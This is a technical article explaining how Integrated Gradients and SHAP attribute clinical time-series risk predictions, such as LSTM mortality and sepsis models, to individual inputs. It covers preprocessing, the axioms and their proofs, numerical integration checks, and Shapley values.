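# Integrated Gradients and SHAP for clinical time-series models: axioms, disagreements and clinical checks

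## Clinical time-series models and what an attribution says

A clinical time-series model uses the measurements recorded during a patient's hospital stay to compute a risk, such as the risk of dying before discharge or of developing sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Many of these models are neural networks with thousands of weights, and reading the weights does not show why the model computes a risk of 10% for one patient and 40% for another. Feature attribution is one way to explain a single prediction. It divides the prediction among the model's inputs, assigning each input a signed number for how much it raised or lowered the result.

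Integrated Gradients and SHAP are two widely used attribution methods. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from a reference input to the patient's data and adds up the model's gradients (its sensitivity to small changes in each input) along the way. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Both methods are based on explicit mathematical axioms, but they can give different answers about the same patient. The differences come partly from the methods and partly from choices people make before running them, such as how to fill gaps in the data, which model output to divide among the inputs, and what to compare the patient with.

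### From the patient's chart to a grid

Hospital records contain measurements taken at irregular times. For example, a nurse charts a heart rate at 10:04, the laboratory returns a lactate at 10:40, and nobody measures lactate again until the evening. To feed a record to a network, researchers divide the stay into equal intervals and put the measurements in a grid with T rows, one per time step, and D columns, one per variable. A single entry, such as heart rate at hour 12, is called a cell.

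*Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) describes a data preparation procedure that several other teams have reused. It starts from 17 physiological variables. If an interval contains several measurements of a variable, the procedure keeps the last one. If it contains none, the procedure copies the most recent earlier value (forward filling), or inserts a preset "normal" value if there is no earlier one. Each variable also gets a missingness flag, a column with 1 where the value was measured and 0 where it was filled in. Categorical variables get one column per category. Finally, the procedure standardises the numeric columns by subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which puts beats per minute and millimoles per litre on comparable scales. The result is 76 numbers per hour, or 3,648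 for the first 48 hours of a stay.

Other groups preprocess the data differently. Na Pattalung, Ingviya and Chaichulee (2021), in *Feature Explanations in Recurrent Neural Networks for Predicting Risk of Mortality*, used one-hour steps for vital signs and eight-hour steps for laboratory values, took the median when an interval held several measurements, and wrote −1 for variables that were never measured. *Multi-Modal Contrastive Learning for Online Clinical Time-Series Applications* (2024) standardises the data first, then fills a gap with zero if there is no earlier value to carry forward, which amounts to assuming the population average. Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2021), in *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark*, used five-minute steps and standardised across all patients together, so a patient whose heart rate is always high still has high heart-rate values after standardisation.

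Forward filling can obscure when the value behind an attribution was measured. In the data for a 2019 competition on predicting sepsis, Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, found that most vital signs had a new value every hour and most laboratory variables only about once a day. In an hourly grid, a laboratory column may therefore hold one real measurement followed by twenty-odd copies of it, and an attribution to "lactate at hour 30" may concern blood drawn at hour 8. The flags also carry information. Clinicians tend to order a lactate when they are worried about a patient, so a model can learn from the order as well as from the result.

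PhysioNet, an online archive of medical data, distributes four public datasets that come up repeatedly in this field:

- MIMIC-III covers 53,423 adult intensive-care stays in Boston from 2001 to 2012, with vital signs roughly every hour, according to Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016), in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*.
- MIMIC-IV, its successor, has grown to 94,458 intensive-care stays from 2008 to 2022 in the version that Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024), in *MIMIC-IV*, released.
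- HiRID holds almost 34,000 intensive-care admissions in Bern from 2008 to 2016. Faltys, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *HiRID, a high time-resolution ICU dataset*, give a new value every two minutes for most bedside monitoring.
- PhysioNet 2019, the sepsis data that Reyna and colleagues assembled, has public hourly records for 40,336 patients from two American hospital systems.

Both MIMIC datasets and part of PhysioNet 2019 come from the same hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. A finding that holds in all three has therefore been tested less independently than one that holds in datasets from three different hospitals.

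### How an LSTM reads the grid

A recurrent network works through the grid one row at a time. After each row it holds a list of numbers, the hidden state, which it combines with the next row. The prediction at hour 48 thus depends on the measurements of hour 48 directly and on all earlier ones through the hidden state. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *TimeSHAP*, point out that an attribution method which varies only the latest row will miss everything that came in through the hidden state. (Their own application was bank fraud, but the point holds for any recurrent network.)

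The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is the most common recurrent network in this field. Each LSTM unit has a memory, cₜ, and a hidden state, hₜ. The memory is called the "cell state", but it is unrelated to the cells of the grid. At hour t, the network does the following:

1. It forms four weighted sums of the new row, xₜ, and the previous hidden state, hₜ₋₁. Three of them pass through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. These are the forget gate fₜ, the input gate iₜ and the output gate oₜ. The remaining sum passes through the function tanh, which gives a number between −1 and 1: the new content, gₜ.
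2. It updates the memory: cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ. The forget gate sets how much old memory stays, and the input gate sets how much new content enters.
3. It computes the new hidden state: hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ). The output gate sets how much of the memory the rest of the network receives.

If a unit has an old memory of 2.0, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5 and new content of 0.8, its new memory is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.2. With an output gate of 0.6, its hidden state is 0.6 × tanh(2.2), or about 0.59.

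The multiplications matter for attribution because they make the effect of one input depend on the value of another, which is called an interaction. Suppose lactate mostly drives the new content of this unit and blood pressure mostly drives its input gate. With the gate at 0.5, the content of 0.8 adds 0.4 to the memory. If a lower blood pressure opens the gate to 0.9, the same lactate adds 0.72. Gates also multiply across time. If a forget gate stays at 0.9, less than 1% of what entered the memory at hour 1 remains at hour 48, compared with about 62% if the gate stays at 0.99.

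The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is similar but has two gates and fewer weights. It performed best among the recurrent networks that Na Pattalung and colleagues compared. It also multiplies gates by content, so the same complication arises.

### One prediction or many, and on which scale

Some models make one prediction per stay. In the mortality task of Harutyunyan and colleagues, the network uses the first 48 hours of data to predict the risk of dying in hospital. The dataset has 21,139 stays, and 13.23% of them ended in death. Other models make a new prediction at every step. In the same benchmark's deterioration task, the network predicts every hour, from the fourth hour onwards, whether the patient will die within the next 24 hours. This produces about 3.4 million predictions, of which only 2.06% were followed by a death. The PhysioNet 2019 sepsis task also uses hourly predictions.

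Each prediction has its own attribution grid, and the numbers mount up quickly. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, worked with seven-day HiRID records of 231 variables at 2,016 time steps. That makes 465,696 cells, and a model that predicts at every step needs a fresh grid of that size each time: nearly a billion attributions for one week of one patient. (Their model was a transformer, which has no recurrent hidden state, but the arithmetic is the same for an LSTM.)

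Attributions also depend on the scale of the model's output. The last layer of a typical risk model computes a score z that can take any value, and a sigmoid turns it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The score is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and log-odds of −2.2 to about 10%. An attribution method can divide either quantity among the inputs, so two analysts with the same model, patient and method can get different attributions if one uses log-odds and the other uses probabilities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, defines the output for models with several classes as the score before its conversion into probabilities. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, presents SHAP values on the probability scale.

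### What the numbers in an attribution grid mean

An attribution is always relative to a baseline, the input or set of inputs with which the method compares the patient's data. Most methods divide f(x) − f(x′) among the input features, where x is the patient's data and x′ is the baseline, in Sarpong and Commey's notation. The comparison makes clinical sense because, as *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) explains, a blood pressure does not indicate risk on its own, but its deviation from a typical value may contribute. Analysts choose what counts as typical, using all zeros, the population mean or a sample of real patients, and each choice changes what the attribution measures.

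The grid below shows attributions for a model with three variables and four hours. Each attribution is in log-odds of death, with the measurement in parentheses. The model's output is −2.2 for the baseline and −0.4 for the patient. All the numbers are invented.

| Variable | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | All hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats/min) | 0.0 (84) | +0.1 (92) | +0.2 (104) | +0.4 (118) | +0.7 |
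| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | −0.1 (124) | 0.0 (118) | +0.3 (102) | +0.7 (88) | +0.9 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | +0.3 (2.6) | 0.0 (2.6, copied) | 0.0 (2.6, copied) | −0.1 (1.4) | +0.2 |
| All variables | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.8 |

Compared with the baseline, this patient's data raised the model's log-odds of death by 1.8, which takes the predicted risk from about 10% to about 40%. Blood pressure accounts for half of the rise, mostly through the reading of 88 at hour 4. The rising heart rate adds 0.7. The raised lactate at hour 1 adds 0.3, and the lower lactate at hour 4 subtracts 0.1.

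Lactate gets zeros at hours 2 and 3 because those cells hold copies and the method assigned the credit to the original value. The zeros do not mean that the patient's lactate was normal then. The change in probability from +0.7 depends on the starting point. Added to the baseline's −2.2, it raises the probability by about 8 percentage points, but as the final step up to −0.4 it raises it by about 15.

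Replacing the reading of 88 with its baseline value would also not necessarily lower the log-odds by exactly 0.7, because inputs to an LSTM can interact. Suppose that in a simpler model low blood pressure alone adds 0.4, a fast heart rate alone adds 0.3, and the two together add 1.2. The attributions have to add up to 1.2, so the method must assign the extra 0.5 to one or both inputs. If it splits the extra equally, blood pressure receives 0.65, although removing the low blood pressure would lower the output by 0.9. This problem disappears in a model without interactions, and *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* notes that the various attribution methods then yield the same result (provided they use the same baseline).

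### Faithfulness, plausibility and causation

A clinician who looks at the +0.7 for blood pressure at hour 4 may have any of three questions in mind: whether the model used that reading (faithfulness), whether using it makes medical sense (plausibility), or whether raising the blood pressure would make the patient safer (causation). The first question is about the model, the second about medical knowledge, and the third about the patient's body.

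Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized many papers on language-processing models for failing to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Following earlier work, they define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because a judge (or a doctor) will act on it in the belief that it describes the model. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by inspecting explanations, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need an explanation.

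In their thought experiment, a system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking displays and make better decisions, although neither display has anything to do with how the model reached its output. Similarly, a trial in which doctors decide better with attributions on the screen would show that the display is useful, but not whether it is faithful to the model.

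The study by Na Pattalung and colleagues shows how easily these questions are confused in practice. Among the laboratory variables, their SHAP values ranked platelet count, blood urea nitrogen and glucose highest in all three databases. They supported the ranking with earlier studies linking each variable to death or critical illness, which is evidence that the ranking is plausible. Creatinine ranked among the least important, even though it is also a marker of kidney function, like urea. The network may have got its information about the kidneys from urea and made little use of creatinine, or the attribution method may have divided the credit badly. Agreement with the medical literature can't settle which explanation is right; that requires changing the inputs and observing how the model responds. A faithful attribution can also surprise a clinician. If a model relies heavily on the flag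 that records whether anyone ordered a lactate test, a faithful attribution will give that flag a large value, and the clinician will have learned something unexpected about the model.

Even a faithful and plausible attribution doesn't by itself establish causation. Suppose a model that predicts death gives a positive attribution to a vasopressor, a drug that raises dangerously low blood pressure. The attribution may be faithful, since patients on vasopressors die more often and the model uses that association. It may also be plausible. But stopping the drug could kill the patient. Sarpong and Commey describe most attribution methods as measuring associations relative to a chosen reference; these are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which hold even more rarely.

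*cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that nobody can interpret attributions unambiguously without causal knowledge. In one of its examples, a feature G is an effect of both the outcome and another feature, C. Suppose G is a blood marker that rises with infection (the outcome) and after surgery (C). A model that predicts infection can use the surgery record to adjust for surgery's effect on the marker, so surgery may receive a negative attribution even though it doesn't protect against infection.

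Na Pattalung and colleagues call their SHAP output a "causal explanation" of the network's decision. The phrase is defensible if it means that changing a number in the input grid changes the model's output. Integrated Gradients and SHAP calculate attributions from the model and its data, without a doctor's judgement or an experiment on a patient. The attributions therefore bear directly only on faithfulness, and even their faithfulness still needs to be tested against the model.

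## Integrated Gradients: definition, axioms and calculation

The simplest measure of an input's importance is the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. Deep-learning software computes the gradients for every cell of a patient's grid in one backward pass through the network, which takes very little computation. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the patient's data, and a network's output often barely responds to them.

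*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients (IG), gives the one-input example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. Only x can have caused this rise, yet the gradient at x = 2 is 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common refinement, still gives 0.

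This flattening, or saturation, occurs throughout an LSTM because sigmoid and tanh both level off. The final sigmoid also flattens the predicted probability. Its slope is 0.25 at log-odds of 0 but about 0.0066 at log-odds of 5 (a risk of 99.3%), so the gradients of the probability shrink almost 40-fold as the model becomes more confident. Working in log-odds removes the flattening from the final sigmoid but not the saturation inside the LSTM.

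### From gradients to Integrated Gradients

IG collects gradients all the way from the baseline to the patient. Let α run from 0 to 1, and let the input at each moment be x′ + α(x − x′). At α = 0.5 every cell is halfway, so a heart rate of 118 with a baseline value of 84 passes through 101. When α grows by a small amount dα, cell i moves by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)dα and changes the output by that distance times the current gradient. Adding up these small changes gives the cell's attribution:

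IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The attribution is the cell's distance from its baseline value times its average gradient along the path from baseline to input. In the saturated example, the input at α is 2α. The gradient is 1 while α is below 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so its average is 0.5. The distance is 2, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

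The sign of an attribution depends on both the input's difference from its baseline and the average gradient. Suppose the baseline systolic pressure is 120 mmHg, the patient's is 88, and the average gradient is −0.022 log-odds per mmHg. The attribution is (88 − 120) × (−0.022), or about +0.7 log-odds, so the low pressure raised the predicted risk. A cell that equals its baseline value always gets 0, even if the model predicts lower risk at that normal value than at abnormal ones.

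### The axioms

Nobody has a list of correct attributions to check a method against. Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate three sources of error: unnatural altered data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. They therefore used axioms, which are properties that a method should have for every model and every input. Aᵢ(f) denotes the attribution to cell i for model f, with the patient x and the baseline x′ held constant.

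- Sensitivity: if x and x′ differ only in cell i, and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then Aᵢ(f) ≠ 0. If a patient matches the baseline in everything except the heart rate at hour 12, and the predicted risk differs, that heart rate must get some credit. Plain gradients fail here.
- Dummy: if f does not depend on xᵢ, then Aᵢ(f) = 0. A temperature column that the network ignores gets zeros, however feverish the patient.
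- Implementation invariance: if f(x) = g(x) for every possible x, then Aᵢ(f) = Aᵢ(g). Two LSTMs that compute the same risk for every grid must give a heart rate the same attribution, even if one has twice as many units.
- Completeness: Σᵢ Aᵢ(f) = f(x) − f(x′). If the log-odds rise from −2.2 at the baseline to −0.4 for the patient, the attributions to the vital signs and all other cells add up to 1.8.
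- Linearity: Aᵢ(af + bg) = aAᵢ(f) + bAᵢ(g). Suppose a hospital averages the log-odds of two networks. If an oxygen saturation gets +0.2 under one and +0.4 under the other, it gets +0.3 under the average.
- Symmetry: if swapping xᵢ and xⱼ never changes f, and the two cells have equal values in x and equal values in x′, then Aᵢ(f) = Aⱼ(f). A model that uses only the mean of two blood-pressure readings must credit two equal readings equally.

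IG satisfies all six. It satisfies implementation invariance because gradients depend only on the function the network computes. Two earlier methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, fail this axiom because they pass credit backwards through the layers using finite differences instead of gradients, and the chain rule doesn't hold for finite differences. Sundararajan and colleagues show two small networks that have identical outputs but receive different attributions under each of these methods.

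The symmetry axiom rarely applies to a recurrent network such as an LSTM because few pairs of its inputs are exactly interchangeable. Swapping the readings from hour 3 and hour 40, for example, nearly always changes the hidden state.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which has its own versions of completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry. These four properties therefore can't explain why Integrated Gradients and SHAP give different attributions for the same patient.

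### Why the attributions add up

Completeness takes three lines to prove. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the model's output along the path. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′) on the left, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the sum of the IG attributions on the right. This is the fundamental theorem for line integrals applied to a straight line. The same argument works for any smooth path between the same endpoints, so completeness is not a reason to prefer the straight one.

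Sensitivity comes almost free. If only one cell differs from the baseline, the others get 0 and that cell must receive the whole difference.

The 2017 paper's condition on f, continuity and differentiability almost everywhere, is too weak for the proof. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, cite Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although its derivative is 0 almost everywhere. Integrating that derivative gives 0 instead of 1. Their corrected version requires f to be Lipschitz continuous (its steepness has an upper limit) and differentiable at almost every point of the path. The path must be specified because a function can be differentiable almost everywhere in its domain but nowhere on the path. For example, the partial derivatives of max(x₁, x₂) do not exist anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the two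 inputs are equal.

A standard LSTM meets the condition because it uses only smooth operations: sums, products, sigmoids and tanh. Smoothness also helps keep attributions stable. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that when the model's gradient is Lipschitz continuous, an IG attribution changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. In networks with ReLU or maximum layers, a tiny change in the data can cause a disproportionately large change in the attributions.

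### The disputed claim of uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that IG is the only method that satisfies the axioms. A path method integrates gradients along some path from the baseline to the input. Their argument rests on two claims, neither of which holds as stated: only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

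The claim about path methods comes from a theorem on cost sharing that Eric Friedman published in 2004. It concerns ways to divide a bill among customers who share a facility. The bill starts at zero and never falls when somebody orders more, and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that neural networks need not meet these conditions. A higher blood pressure may lower the predicted risk, for example, and attributions are often negative. Without these conditions, the axioms also allow paths that move an input away from its baseline value and back.

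Their counterexample is f = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). If x₁ represents a fast heart rate and x₂ a fall in blood pressure, both rescaled, this patient has a fast heart rate and normal blood pressure. The output is 0 at both the baseline and the input. Along the straight line between them, x₂ stays at 0, so both attributions are 0. Another path goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), then to (1, 0). Raising x₂ changes nothing while x₁ is 0. Raising x₁ then increases the output by 1, and returning x₂ to 0 decreases it by 1. The attributions are therefore +1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. They add up to the correct total of 0, and the method satisfies all four axioms, but it gives blood pressure an attribution of −1 even though its value is the same at the input as at the baseline.

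Lundstrom and colleagues correct the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It says that if moving inputs from their baseline values towards the patient's values never lowers the output, no attribution may be negative. The detour violates this axiom. The only methods that satisfy it along with completeness, linearity and dummy are averages over monotone paths, on which no input reverses direction. The proof covers smooth functions, and an extension covers many ReLU networks. IG is one such average, with all the weight on the straight line. Baseline Shapley is another, because it averages over paths that switch the inputs one at a time. The corrected theorem therefore still doesn't single out IG over this form of SHAP.

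The symmetry claim has a smaller flaw. The symmetry axiom applies only when two inputs have the same baseline value and the same patient value, so Lerma and Lucas can satisfy it with a path that is straight in those cases and curved in others. They admit that the construction is artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, found sets of axioms that uniquely determine IG. In one of them, IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance means that a change of units does not change the attributions. For example, a model that reads temperature in Celsius must give the same attributions as the same model rewritten for Fahrenheit. Standardising the columns of a patient's grid therefore does not alter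 IG, provided that the baseline still represents the same measurements.

Three other characterisations apply to baseline attribution methods in general. The first uses linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. Proportionality means that if a model depends only on the sum of its inputs, each input's credit relative to a zero baseline is proportional to its size. The second uses completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetric monotonicity. Symmetric monotonicity means that if one input's gradient is at least as steep as another's everywhere, its credit per unit of change must be at least as large. Networks with ReLU need an adjusted version. The third starts from products of powers and shares credit according to the exponents.

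Each result is only as persuasive as its extra axiom. Proportionality makes sense for investors who put dollars into a common fund, but less sense for adding blood pressure in millimetres of mercury to heart rate in beats per minute. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves say it looks more natural in cost sharing. They also doubt that a single best attribution method exists.

### A calculation by hand

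Let f = u·p², where u is a patient's urea and p the fall in blood pressure, each rescaled so that the baseline value is 0 and the patient's value is 1. The output rises from 0 to 1. The gradients are p² for u and 2up for p. On the straight line both inputs equal α, so the gradients become α² and 2α². Integrated from 0 to 1, they give 1/3 for u and 2/3 for p. The exponent rule of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn gives this at once: p appears twice in the product and u once. (Baseline Shapley gives 1/2 to each.)

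A real network has no such formula for its gradients, so software samples them at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the path into m equal steps, average the gradients at the ends of the steps, and multiply by the distance. With four steps, α is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The average of α² is 0.469, and p's attribution is twice that. Because these gradients grow along the path, sampling at the end of each step always overestimates the attribution. Sampling at the middle of each step, at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, is much more accurate.

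| Calculation | Attribution to u | Attribution to p | Sum | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Right endpoints, 4 steps | 0.469 | 0.938 | 1.406 | +0.406 |
| Midpoints, 4 steps | 0.328 | 0.656 | 0.984 | −0.016 |
| Right endpoints, 50 steps | 0.343 | 0.687 | 1.030 | +0.030 |

For this function, using 4 midpoints leaves a smaller gap than using 50 right endpoints. With m steps, the right-endpoint gap is roughly 3/(2m) and the midpoint gap is 1/(4m²), so doubling the steps roughly halves the first and quarters the second. Bringing the gap below 1% takes 151 right-endpoint steps or 6 midpoint steps.

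Gauss–Legendre integration sets both the positions and the weights of the points. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* that m points are enough to integrate any polynomial up to degree 2m − 1 exactly, so two points suffice for u·p². They designed a graph neural network made entirely of polynomials, for which eight points gave exact attributions up to rounding. LSTMs contain sigmoids and tanh, which are not polynomials, so no finite number of points guarantees exact attributions for them.

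### Choosing the number of steps

Exact attributions satisfy completeness, so if the numerical attributions don't add up to the required total, the approximation has an error. Feng and colleagues prove that, for the step sums above, the completeness gap equals the error in integrating the total gradient along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the gap every time and adding steps if it is too large. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the required total.

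Recurrent networks may need more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM-based translation system because the network was highly nonlinear. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) chose 500 steps for three large language models and 1,000 for a fourth, but *Modelling EHR timeseries by restricting feature interaction* (2019) used only 50 when applying IG to hospital records. The right number depends on how sharply the gradient changes along the path. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate error bound for sums that evaluate the integrand at the start of each step. The bound is the sum, over all steps, of half the integrand's rate of change times the square of the step's width. If a gate opens abruptly halfway along the path, the steps where it opens contribute most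 of the error.

Captum, a widely used attribution library for PyTorch, uses 50 Gauss–Legendre steps by default, according to its *Integrated Gradients* documentation page. It returns the completeness gap, called the "convergence delta", only if the user asks for it.

A 5% tolerance is loose for clinical grids. In the invented patient of the previous section, the log-odds rose by 1.8, and 5% of that is 0.09, almost as large as the −0.1 for lactate at hour 4. A stricter procedure would be:

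1. Start with 50 midpoint or Gauss–Legendre steps and compute the gap, ΣIGᵢ − [f(x) − f(x′)], with everything on the same scale.
2. If the gap exceeds 1% of the output difference in either direction, double the steps and repeat.
3. If the output difference is close to zero, a percentage is meaningless. Use an absolute limit well below the smallest attribution of interest, such as 0.01 log-odds.
4. Once the gap is small enough, double the steps again and compare the individual cells.

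Comparing individual cells matters because their errors can cancel in the total. Take f = a² − b², with both inputs going from 0 to 1. The exact attributions are +1 and −1. Four right-endpoint steps give +1.25 and −1.25, so each is 25% too large in magnitude, yet the gap between their sum and the change in f is zero. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides an image classifier's output among routes through the network. The gap in the total was below 1% of the output difference even at 8 steps, the smallest number tested. The paper compared the individual contributions separately with their values at 512 steps, and 64 steps were enough.

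If the gap does not shrink, the cause is usually an error in the set-up. The analyst may have computed attributions for the log-odds but compared their sum with a change in probability, or may have left on dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

Extra steps add relatively little computation, because each one gives the gradients for all 3,648 cells of a 48-hour grid at once. The number of predictions to explain matters more. A model that predicts every hour from hour 4 to hour 48 makes 45 predictions per patient, so explaining them all at 50 steps each takes 2,250 forward and backward passes.

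### What the axioms leave open

IG satisfies its axioms for any baseline x′, so a perfect completeness score doesn't show that the baseline was sensible. If the user doesn't supply a baseline, Captum uses zeros without warning. In standardised data, zero is the population mean of every numeric variable.

The path from baseline to input is also a choice. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that a few axioms determine the attribution formula once a smooth path is chosen, but the choice of path still has to be justified. Straight paths can give misleading attributions. In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) trained a small network to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points. Its output was nearly flat except at the boundary between them, so points well inside one crescent should have received similar attributions. IG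 gave some of them very different attributions because their straight paths ran mostly through the steep region at the boundary. Large positive attributions to one coordinate cancelled large negative ones to the other, and completeness still held.

They propose a curved path that avoids steep regions and a new axiom that the absolute attributions must add up to the absolute change in output. That axiom is too strong for a risk model because it forbids attributions of opposite sign. If f = a − b and both inputs go from 0 to 1, every path, including theirs, correctly gives attributions of +1 and −1. It is ordinary for a patient's falling pressure to raise the risk while an improving lactate lowers it. Large opposing attributions are still a reason to look more closely, especially if they change a great deal between similar patients.

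The points along the path may also be unlike any real patient. *TIMING* (2025), which adapts IG to time series, notes that with a zero baseline every intermediate point is a scaled-down copy of the patient's series. The training data may never have included such series, so the model's gradients there may mean little. Some intermediate values are realistic, such as a heart rate of 101 on a path from 84 to 118. But a missingness flag of 0.5 is impossible in real data, because a test such as lactate was either measured or not. Nor can a patient be half alert and half unresponsive, as the path implies when level of consciousness has one column per category.

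*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026), a study of genetic data, observes that rounding each cell to a permitted value can still produce a combination that nobody has. It therefore uses paths that pass through real members of the dataset. *Modelling EHR timeseries by restricting feature interaction* avoids half-measured values more simply. Its baseline is a patient with the same measurements at the same times, all set to the population median, so the timing of the tests never changes along the path. The drawback is that the decision to order a test cannot receive any attribution.

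## SHAP: Shapley values, value functions and estimators

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) treats a prediction as the payoff of a team game in which the inputs are the players. Shapley methods switch cells from their baseline values to the patient's values one at a time and average each cell's effect on the prediction over every possible order, whereas IG moves all the cells at once. Lundberg and Lee (2017) named the approach in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and proposed several ways to approximate it.

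### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley published his rule in 1953. It needs a value function, v(S), that gives the payoff for every group of players S, called a coalition. For a risk model, v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S count as known.

Suppose again that low blood pressure alone adds 0.4 to the log-odds, a fast heart rate alone adds 0.3, and the two together add 1.2. If blood pressure joins first, it contributes 0.4 and heart rate then contributes 0.8. If heart rate joins first, it contributes 0.3 and blood pressure then contributes 0.9. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 0.65 for blood pressure and 0.55 for heart rate, and they add up to 1.2.

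With d inputs there are d! orderings. If P is the set of inputs that come before input i in an ordering, then

φᵢ = (1/d!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)], summed over all orderings.

Many orderings put the same set in front of i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the members of S before i and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the rest after it. Grouping those orderings gives the subset formula:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all S that do not contain i.

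With three inputs, the weight is 1/3 when an input joins the empty coalition, 1/6 when it joins each of the other two inputs alone, and 1/3 when it joins both.

Averaging over feature orderings can hide contributions of opposite sign. Lundberg and Lee describe a "sickness score" that is 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, the fever raises the score by 5 if it is added first and lowers it by 3 if it is added second. Its Shapley value is the average, +1, which is a fair share of the total but a poor description of its effect in either order.

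Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry. In his version, these axioms apply to the value function, not the model. Under dummy, for example, a player who never changes v gets 0. Sarpong and Commey outline the proof. Any value function with v = 0 for the empty coalition is a weighted sum of all-or-nothing games, each of which has value 1 if every member of some set has joined and 0 otherwise. In such a game, players outside the set get 0 by dummy, and members get equal shares by symmetry and completeness. By linearity, each player's total is the weighted sum of their shares across the games. In the example above, v is 0.4 times the game for blood pressure, plus 0.3 times the game for heart rate, plus 0.5 times the game that needs both, so blood pressure gets 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65.

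### SHAP's axioms and the uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee used a different set of axioms:

- Local accuracy: the attributions, plus the output when no inputs are known, equal the model's output for the patient. This is completeness under another name.
- Missingness: an input that is absent from the case being explained gets 0. This differs from dummy, which concerns inputs that never matter. It also has little to do with missing laboratory tests, since a forward-filled lactate is present in the grid like any other number.
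- Consistency: if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much to every coalition as before, its attribution must not fall. For example, if a hospital retrains its model and lactate now adds more to the risk whatever else is known, lactate's attribution can't go down.

H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that consistency, completeness and symmetry together determine the Shapley value, so consistency can replace both dummy and linearity. Dummy follows from these three axioms in two steps. In a game where every coalition has value 0, symmetry and completeness imply that every player receives 0. A player who never contributes anything in another game has the same contributions as in the zero game, so consistency implies that the player receives 0 there too.

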